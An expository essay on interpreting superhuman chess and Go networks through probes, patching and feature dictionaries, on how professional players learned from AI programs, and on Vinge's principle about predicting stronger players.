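A network passes a position through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, from the output of the layers before it. The last activations determine the probability the network assigns to each move and its estimate of the game's result.

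### Probes

A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to read a concept from the activations of one layer. Chess players say that a side has the *bishop pair* if it still has both its dark-squared and its light-squared bishop. A short program can label any position 1 if the player to move has the pair and 0 if not. Researchers record a layer's activations z₁, z₂ and so on for many labelled positions, then look for weights that make the sum

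w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

large when the label is 1 and small when it is 0. The network itself stays fixed. If the sum also gives the right answer for new positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the chess network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself. They explained in a 2021 preprint of the study that the result matters because people would struggle to follow even a faithful explanation of a network's decisions if strong networks had nothing resembling human concepts.

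The researchers tested 116 concepts of their own, along with the parts of the engine Stockfish 8's evaluation formula. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and repeated this for every layer and many stages of the network's training. For comparison, they also probed the raw input and a network with random parameters.

Most concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 of the million in training. After that, the scores rose quickly over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off or fell. Litman (2026) notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the bishop pair is easiest to read late in training and in the middle to late layers.

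A probe can also succeed on information that the network hardly uses. Probes could read Stockfish's *imbalance* term from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last one. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's estimate of the result from six Stockfish terms, imbalance got almost no weight. Material became important first during training, followed by king safety and mobility. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the fitted weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

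Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 because it valued material better, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety. His account fits the measurements well.

These general facts about what the network contains and when it acquired it don't allow anyone to predict its moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening in which strong players consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave it 6% and 8% and strongly preferred the alternative. These are the chance differences Hobson pointed out.

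### Changing the network to see what it uses

To find out whether a network uses some part of its activity, researchers change that part and see how this affects the network's move. *Ablation* removes the part, usually by setting it to zero. *Activation patching* replaces it with the values that the same part has in a slightly different position.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du used patching to study how Leela Zero handles ladders. Each of the network's 40 layers has 256 *channels*, which are 19 by 19 grids of activations that correspond roughly to the points of the board. Du took a board where the ladder works and patched in activations from a board where a stone blocks it. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9% of the full change in the network's output between the two boards. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

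Information can travel at most two points across the board in each layer, so the network reaches its judgement almost as soon as information about the blocking stone can arrive. Du concluded that Leela Zero was probably using simple heuristics rather than playing out the ladder internally. She had found a few channels that looked as if they were playing it out, but patching showed they had no effect on the move. Someone who had only seen pictures of these channels could easily have been misled.

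Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the recommended moves changed completely but the channel looked almost the same. The channel also handles only one of the four directions a ladder can take. Du tried to trace how the channel forms and identified 154 contributing parts, which together recovered only about 40% of the channel's effect.

Du did make one successful prediction. From the network's weights, she worked out that it uses the top edge of the board to store the value of passing, and that activity in the third row from the bottom also raises that value a little. Rotating the board doesn't change the game, so a perfect player would treat all four rotations of a position alike. Du predicted that the network would give passing a higher probability in the rotation that put its favoured moves in that row, and the probability there was two to three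 times as high as in the other rotations. The positions were artificial, and passing is rarely a serious option, but a person who studied only the program's games would have had little reason to test this.

### Signs of looking ahead

Chess provides better evidence that a network can take future moves into account. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and used only the network's move probabilities, which are enough to reach a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess, where the strongest people are rated roughly 3,000. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its *attention heads* move information between squares.

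The researchers wanted positions that Leela couldn't solve by surface patterns alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network couldn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives mate on h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's answer but barely affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations with those from the changed board, one square at a time. If Leela chose its first move without considering the player's second, the square where the second move would land should matter no more than most others. Replacing the activations for that square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential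 of the 61 squares used for comparison would have cut it only to 37%.

One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Setting a single attention value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the odds by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%.

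Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the puzzle above, the rook heads would carry the information that a rook on h4 gives mate. When the researchers stopped information flowing out of the later move's square in the heads for the relevant piece, the odds fell by at least the same factor in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe also identified the square of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network's parameters were random.

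This explains part of why the network chose a move, and the agreement between three different methods makes it convincing. But Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how Leela looks ahead, and they chose positions where it was especially likely to. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. In an online post about the paper, Jenner calls the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

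The tests follow a single line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a response to Jenner and colleagues, disputes that this look-ahead amounts to search.

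### Reading a move from the middle layers

The last stage of a network turns activations into move probabilities. With a technique called the *logit lens*, researchers can feed it the activations of an earlier layer to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In Leela Zero, Du found that the result didn't look much like the final output until after layer 30 of 40.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the technique to the network that Jenner and colleagues studied and treats each layer as a separate player. In a tournament, the player that used only the input was rated 351. Strength rose to 993 by layer 5 and then hardly changed, reaching 1,082 at layer 10. The second-to-last layer reached 1,670 and the full network 2,268. The last layer therefore added almost 600 points, where a lead of 200 already corresponds to scoring about three points out of four.

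That layer also sometimes replaces a winning move with a worse one, because of the learned preference for safe play described earlier. Using almost the same selection as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and 8,648 that they call *forgotten puzzles*, which an earlier layer solves but the final output doesn't. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate.

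With 15 layers, one of them might find the right move by luck. The researchers tested this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and the results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still read the player's second move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer. The network also estimates the result of the game, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network prefers.

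To test the explanation, the researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves improve king safety, create threats or reduce the opponent's threats. The late layers give more weight to safety. They then found a change in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it at the second-to-last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

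The same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. It probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The puzzle results don't show how the change would affect ordinary games, and the researchers can't say how the late layers produce the preference for safety.

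### Splitting activity into features

Researchers must name a concept before they can probe for it. Another approach is to train an additional model that rewrites each layer's computation as a sum of a few items, called *features*, from a large dictionary. Each feature is active on only a small share of squares, and researchers name it afterwards by looking for what those squares have in common.

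Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for a newer Leela network. Without search, the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and it won all five games against a player on the research team rated above 2,100. The researchers built two dictionaries for each of its 15 layers, one for the attention part and one for the rest. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, for a total of about 490,000, and 30 features from each dictionary are active on any one square.

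Three chess players, rated above 2,100, 2,000 and 1,000, scored samples of the features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their active squares looked. Features from outside the attention part of the network averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, well above the 2.05 average for individual neurons. With only three judges, this is a rough measure.

Because the rules of chess are exact, the researchers could also test their labels by program. One feature is active on enemy knights and nowhere else. The labels for tactical features are less reliable. One such feature is labelled as marking squares where the player's own queen or rook can give mate, and this was true 64.5% of the time the feature was active. Another is labelled as marking cases where a check leads to the player losing a rook or queen. This was true 71.5% of the time the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6%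 of the cases that fit the description. Lin and colleagues think the network makes finer distinctions than the rules in their programs do. This is plausible, but it means the labels don't yet fully describe what the features detect.

To trace a decision, the researchers remove features one at a time and measure how the probability of the move changes. They keep the 200 most influential features and measure how those affect each other. In their main example, the network prefers another move to a mate in one. White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can mate by capturing the pawn on h7, which Black's rook on f7 can't defend because a black knight stands between them. The network gives the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%.

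| Change made by the researchers | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's protection from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of the features that use those links | 0.7% |
| Copy the signal for "covered by the enemy rook" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's own pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Keep the pawn, but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

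The first few changes affect the mate as a chess player would expect. The last two are strange, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's queen and king seem safe, which leads the network to a more cautious move. They tested two steps in this explanation. One test raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and the other lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn's feature raised the probability of the mate by 62 points. Effects like these don't simply add up, but the explanation still seems to be missing most of the path from the pawn to the decision.

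The paper gives no overall figure for how much of a decision its traces account for. The nearest measure is that the dictionaries reproduce more than 60% of the variation in the output of each part of the network. That figure measures activations, and a small error in them could change a move or leave it unaffected. The researchers couldn't identify a meaning for some features, and language models couldn't label features reliably. The method can explain single moves on request, but each explanation takes expert work, and the researchers selected the examples.

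An explanation of one move also explains little about the alternatives in the same position. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlap by about 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network ranks one far above the other.

### Networks that are easier to read

A network's design can make it easier to interpret. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of transformer whose attention is the sum of two parts, one based on the content of the squares and the other on the geometry of the board. For a rook on c1, the content part might highlight important pieces across the board, while the geometric part highlights the squares a rook's move away. Their sum would then highlight a pinned enemy knight on c5.

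Monroe and colleagues checked this division on 30,000 positions by measuring how similar the attention patterns are.

| Average correlation | Geometric part | Content part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square in different positions | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.82 |

The geometric part depends mostly on the square and the content part mostly on the position, but the geometric part also changes during a game. In one head, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mainly king moves near the end.

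The design also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions that used it beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. This is evidence that a network can be easier to read without being weaker. But the correlations above, and the dictionary of 8,192 features that the researchers trained, come from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and predicts 57.1% of their moves. Finding forks and pins is less surprising in a network that learned from human games. The researchers labelled only a sample of the features and call their results preliminary, so for the superhuman version they have shown more clearly where information goes but very little about why it plays a particular move.

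Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so Litman could vary its skill without changing its parameters. He removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2,500, and measured the effect on moves such as knight forks. As the rating rose, the computation that mattered for knight forks moved 0.88 layers deeper on average. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as important and accounted for 30% of the total effect at the highest rating. A researcher who had identified the heads that mattered for forks at 700 would have missed much of the computation at 2,500. Litman reports full results for only one size of the network, with 23 million parameters.

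### Concepts that people don't have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) object in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that people usually study these machines through human knowledge, which limits what they can discover. A probe for the bishop pair, for example, can only find the bishop pair. If a network's strength comes partly from concepts that no one has named, a long list of successful probes could make people overestimate how well they understand it.

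McGrath and colleagues' own results support this worry. Their probes stopped improving halfway through the network, and they concluded that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something outside their list of concepts. Stockfish's formula for threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero as it trained, then harder again as it grew stronger. When the researchers split the activations into patterns without naming concepts in advance, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

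Feature dictionaries avoid part of this problem because nobody chooses the features beforehand. But a person still has to recognise what each feature means, and familiar ideas are easiest to recognise. Lin and colleagues' low coverage for some tactical labels may be a sign of this, because a feature can look like a known tactic in its strongest examples and follow a different rule elsewhere. Patching is less vulnerable because it measures whether a part of the network matters without anyone having to name it. Du showed that 154 parts contribute to channel 118 but could not say what they do. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

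### The network without the search

Nearly all of the work above examines what the network does with a single position, without the search that chooses moves in a match. Jenner and colleagues left out search to study what happens inside the network. Even without search, a network's move can be chosen in different ways. Monroe and colleagues' strongest network solves 93.5% of a set of puzzles when it plays its most probable move, and 97.2% when it tries every legal move and plays the one with the best estimated result.

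*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* includes one of the few direct comparisons with search. The researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, and that move came first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The full engine also solves these puzzles with enough search, although the last layer's mistake slows it down. A correct explanation of why the network rejects a sacrifice would therefore wrongly predict that the program rejects it in a serious game.

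To fully explain a match move, researchers would have to interpret the network at the thousands of positions the search examines and combine the results, which none of these studies attempts. Move 37 became AlphaGo's first choice only through search, so interpreting the policy network at that one position might have explained why the move looked unlikely, but not why AlphaGo played it.

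## What human players have learned from superhuman programs

People can learn from a program without explaining its decisions, by studying what it plays and trying similar moves. Professional Go players have done this for about ten years. In one experiment, four chess grandmasters did the same with positions that researchers had chosen to illustrate ideas specific to AlphaZero. The experiment used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

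### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The experiment is the last stage of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps with a task. Inside AlphaZero, they represent it as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, which work like a probe's. Instead of positions that a person has labelled, the method uses AlphaZero's search:

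1. Run the search from a position and take the line of play it prefers.
2. Take several lines that the search explored and rejected, some of which branch off at the first move and others a move or two later. Skip any that the search rated about as highly as the preferred line.
3. Find weights that give the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. Among these, choose the weights with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

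Suppose a layer has only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3. The second activation alone therefore distinguishes the lines, and whatever it responds to is a candidate concept. A preferred line may also avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, so the researchers also looked for weights that gave it the lower score. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

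Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each candidate, they collected example positions in which the weights separate the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the finished network's move in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the cases the researchers show, the student improved faster on a concept's own examples than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it had reached a level that takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

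The second filter tests whether a concept is new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each list of weights from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used, which removed a further 27.1%. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The second filter gives limited evidence that a concept is new to people, because it compares games rather than knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea that they rarely get to play, and a network may represent its own style of play in more detail than anyone else's.

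All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried to solve some of the puzzles unaided, then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main variations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and last stages and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

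| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

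The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts can hardly be below 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the experiment had no comparison group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same test. After a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may simply look harder for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and think such experienced players are less prone to it. Their test on networks did include this comparison, and the student networks that trained on random positions also improved, though less. Some of the grandmasters' gain may likewise not depend on the specific concepts they studied.

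A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally good alternative would have counted as a mistake. The test also doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody could tell them the principle behind the examples. The researchers' best description of the bishop concept is that it uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, which would fit many plans. They admit that it may not be clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. Still, the lesson seems to have improved the grandmasters' unaided play in certain kinds of position.

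Schut, Tomašev and colleagues concluded in the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". In the 2025 version, they describe the human test as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. The later wording fits the evidence better because the first filter kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from a small set of examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about the rest of what AlphaZero knows.

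### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, though it is observational. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The grade compares the winning chances after the professional's move with those after KataGo's preferred move. The average grade barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

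The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. This move tends to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 it started to come earlier. Before the programs, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 lower. Both kinds of move improved, the new ones by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60.

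AlphaGo's games alone seem to have taught professionals little. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move Leela Zero would have chosen. If Leela Zero's move would leave a 54% chance and the player's move leaves 50%, the loss is 4 percentage points. The average loss was 3.5 points, and it hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. After that it fell clearly, but only in about the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, it stayed almost the same.

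*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. The quality of professional moves was stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals improved once they could observe a program's reasoning and not only its moves. AlphaGo had left about a hundred published games, including 50 against itself. With Leela Zero and a display tool such as Lizzie, players could enter any position from their own games and see an estimated winning chance for each candidate move. They could also follow the likely continuations and test their own ideas, as Nate Morse does with KataGo.

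"Reasoning" is a loose term here, since the tools don't explain their estimates. The free programs also gave players much more material to study, because players could get an estimate for any position. The timing alone doesn't show whether the continuations or the amount of practice made the difference.

Military service in South Korea provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29. Professionals in service can play in at most one tournament a month, and they have neither the time nor the computers to study with a program. Shin, Kim and Kim compared players who were in service when the programs appeared, and had no access to them for at least six months, with everyone else. The players in service showed no significant improvement. After the free programs came out, the other players cut their average loss over the first 50 moves by 0.28 points more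 than those in service (standard error 0.09). Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of the free programs, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13), which could easily be chance.

Military service might make players worse for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the comparison with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo. They found no significant difference. This makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, but players in service miss both the computer and the discussions in which colleagues pass on what the programs have shown them. In 2015, when openings were changing more slowly, missing those discussions would have mattered much less. Some of the 0.28 points may therefore have come from other people who had learned from the programs first.

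Top chess players show no such jump. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions from 1985 to 2021, in games by the top 20 players, juniors and seniors, with those of a strong version of Stockfish. The quality of decisions mostly improved steadily. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived, but the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. This is surprising because Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style.

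The best available chess engine had reached the rating of the strongest human players by 2006. Chess professionals had therefore learned from superhuman engines for over a decade before the new engines arrived, while Go professionals got their first superhuman programs within about two years. The chess study also leaves out the first ten moves of each game, so it would miss some of the gains in opening preparation.

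### Copying moves or learning reasons

Go players followed authorities long before they had strong programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move for White that was increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Professionals have even more reason to follow a program that beats all of them.

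Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21, so no one could have memorised a whole-board answer. Replies played just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice improved too. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game, even when those moves differed from KataGo's choice.

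Professionals can't be reciting whole sequences from memory, then, but they may still be copying smaller pieces. A player can memorise a corner sequence and use it on a board nobody has seen before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which the study tools also show. The 5.8 million moves all come from the first 60 moves of their games, so they give no evidence about later play. Shin, Kim and Kim's Korean data cover the middle game, where the professionals hadn't improved by early 2020. That may be because they had mostly learned openings and local patterns, or because the middle game is so varied and complicated that judgement improves more slowly there. None of these Go studies asked a player to explain a move.

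A case of cheating gives a rough idea of how well a professional would play by fully copying a program. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online tournament match, as she later admitted. Shin, Kim and Kim found that she lost an average of 1.02 percentage points of winning chance per move over the first 50 moves of that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches. The gain of 0.28 points that they attribute to studying with free programs is about a fifth of this difference. One young player's match is limited evidence, but professionals who only study with a program are evidently still far from reproducing its play.

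Go players had little to learn from programs about the first few moves. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He mainly tracked Black's first move and White's reply, which largely determine what sort of opening follows. The mix of these openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The rate of change in moves three to five also rose briefly, and a comparison of the first 50 moves found no new family of openings. Programs that learned without human games start in much the same ways as people. The new moves that Shin and colleagues found are therefore mostly new continuations of old openings.

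The style of play has changed more. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. The researchers use KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point, add a stone at random, and record how the estimates shift for each group and contested area. A position has high "tension" when one added stone often changes the prospects of several areas at once. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners fight constantly at close quarters. Among professionals, it has risen since about 2008, most sharply in 2016–2019, and has stayed high. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as strong programs do, and improvement alone doesn't explain the change.

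Professionals may not be able to handle all the complications they now accept. In balanced positions their error rate climbs steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' seems to stay low. The link with superhuman programs is looser than the paper's title suggests, since the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when the best programs were much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues warn that without careful teaching, learners may passively copy a program's output and leave the hard thinking to it.

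Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested how well people preserve a solution that goes against their habits. Their 177 online participants looked for the best eight-step path through a small network, where each step gained or lost points. People tend to avoid a path that starts with a large loss, even if a bigger gain follows. The participants formed chains of eight, in which each person saw the previous player's solution before choosing their own. In half of the chains, a program that would accept early losses played second. The next person did better as a result, but the advantage soon disappeared down the chain because people copied less faithfully when a solution conflicted with their habits.

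These participants had 15 seconds to enter a path and could not ask the program anything. A professional can go back to KataGo every evening, and so doesn't have to rely on memory alone to retain an uncomfortable idea.

### A gap of about two stones

A three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 measured the gap between KataGo and the best human player, Shin Jin-seo. Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 18 points by KataGo's estimates. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

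Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought three stones would give him the advantage, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead until the end. But he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

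| Game | Moves | Result | Estimated lead at the start | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | about 18 | about −29 |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | about 18 | 4.5 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | about 18 | 11.5 |

In the first game, KataGo placed its second stone, move 3, unusually far from one of Shin's corner stones, a choice that Morse called astoundingly unlikely. Shin judged that it cost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. He still had a clear lead in the middle of the game. On move 103 he tried to split White's groups in the centre and on the lower side, and the estimate favoured White for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right corner.

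In the second game, he used knowledge from programs to leave KataGo less room. He played a long corner sequence he had memorised, which settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and roughly five minutes. He chose it over a shorter, less complicated version. Later he broke his own rule against fighting and cut a large white group in two on move 102. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he told reporters he had checked the clock first and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. At one point his estimated winning chance fell to 89%, and he briefly thought he might lose.

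In the third game, KataGo opened differently again, and Shin built territory and avoided complicated fights. His estimated winning chance never fell below 95%, according to International Business Times.

Shin's preparation helped him only in positions he had studied. He knew the long sequence perfectly and could see that KataGo's odd move in the first game was slightly bad, but he couldn't work out from this how to play the unfamiliar position that followed. Even in the games he won, he gave back about 14 points and 7 points of his starting lead, which he wouldn't have had in an even game.

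Before the match, some analysts suggested that Shin might need as many as six stones, and many experts would have counted a single win as a success. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional of the highest rank, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. That is plausible given how much professional play has improved since 2017, but we can't test how Shin would have done in 2016.

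Two stones may also understate the gap. After the match, Shin said that AI's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. KataGo's search looks for the move that does best against strong replies, not the one most likely to make a tired human go wrong. A Go program designed to exploit human mistakes, as Jansen's rook defences were, might give Shin more trouble at a two-stone handicap than KataGo did.

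## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Before his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo was sure he would lose to it on even terms. But he couldn't predict its moves, and its third move in the first game made a month of preparation useless. People who face a much stronger player can often predict the result better than the moves.

### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this idea to programs. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to create.) The argument runs as follows:

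1. Suppose a person could say, unaided and in the time a game allows, which move a program would make in every position.
2. That person could make the same moves in their own games.
3. The result of a game depends only on the moves, so the person would do as well as the program.
4. But the program does better than any unaided person.
5. So no unaided person can predict its move in every position.

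The conclusion rules out predicting every move, but a person may still predict most of them, because many moves are obvious, such as recapturing a queen. Someone who predicts 39 moves out of 40 can still lose the game by getting one wrong. The conclusion also doesn't rule out explaining moves, since a player who would never have found a move can sometimes check afterwards that it wins.

The word "unaided" is also needed because anyone with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it. A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could even do the calculation on paper, so the program might only be faster than people, not better. That is true in principle, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 380 years to repeat one second of its work.

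The principle also does not apply where people already know optimal play. No player can be stronger at Nim than a person who applies the binary rule correctly. That person may still guess wrongly which of two winning moves a program will choose, but the wrong guess gives the program no advantage.

### The same forecast with opposite expectations

Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure of a stronger player's moves but confident of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. At every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

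Suppose only one of two moves, A and B, wins, and you can't tell which. You give each a 50% chance of winning.

| | If A wins | If B wins | Your forecast | Chance of the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue plays | A | B | 50% A, 50% B | close to 100% |
| RandomBlue plays | A or B at random | A or B at random | 50% A, 50% B | 50% |

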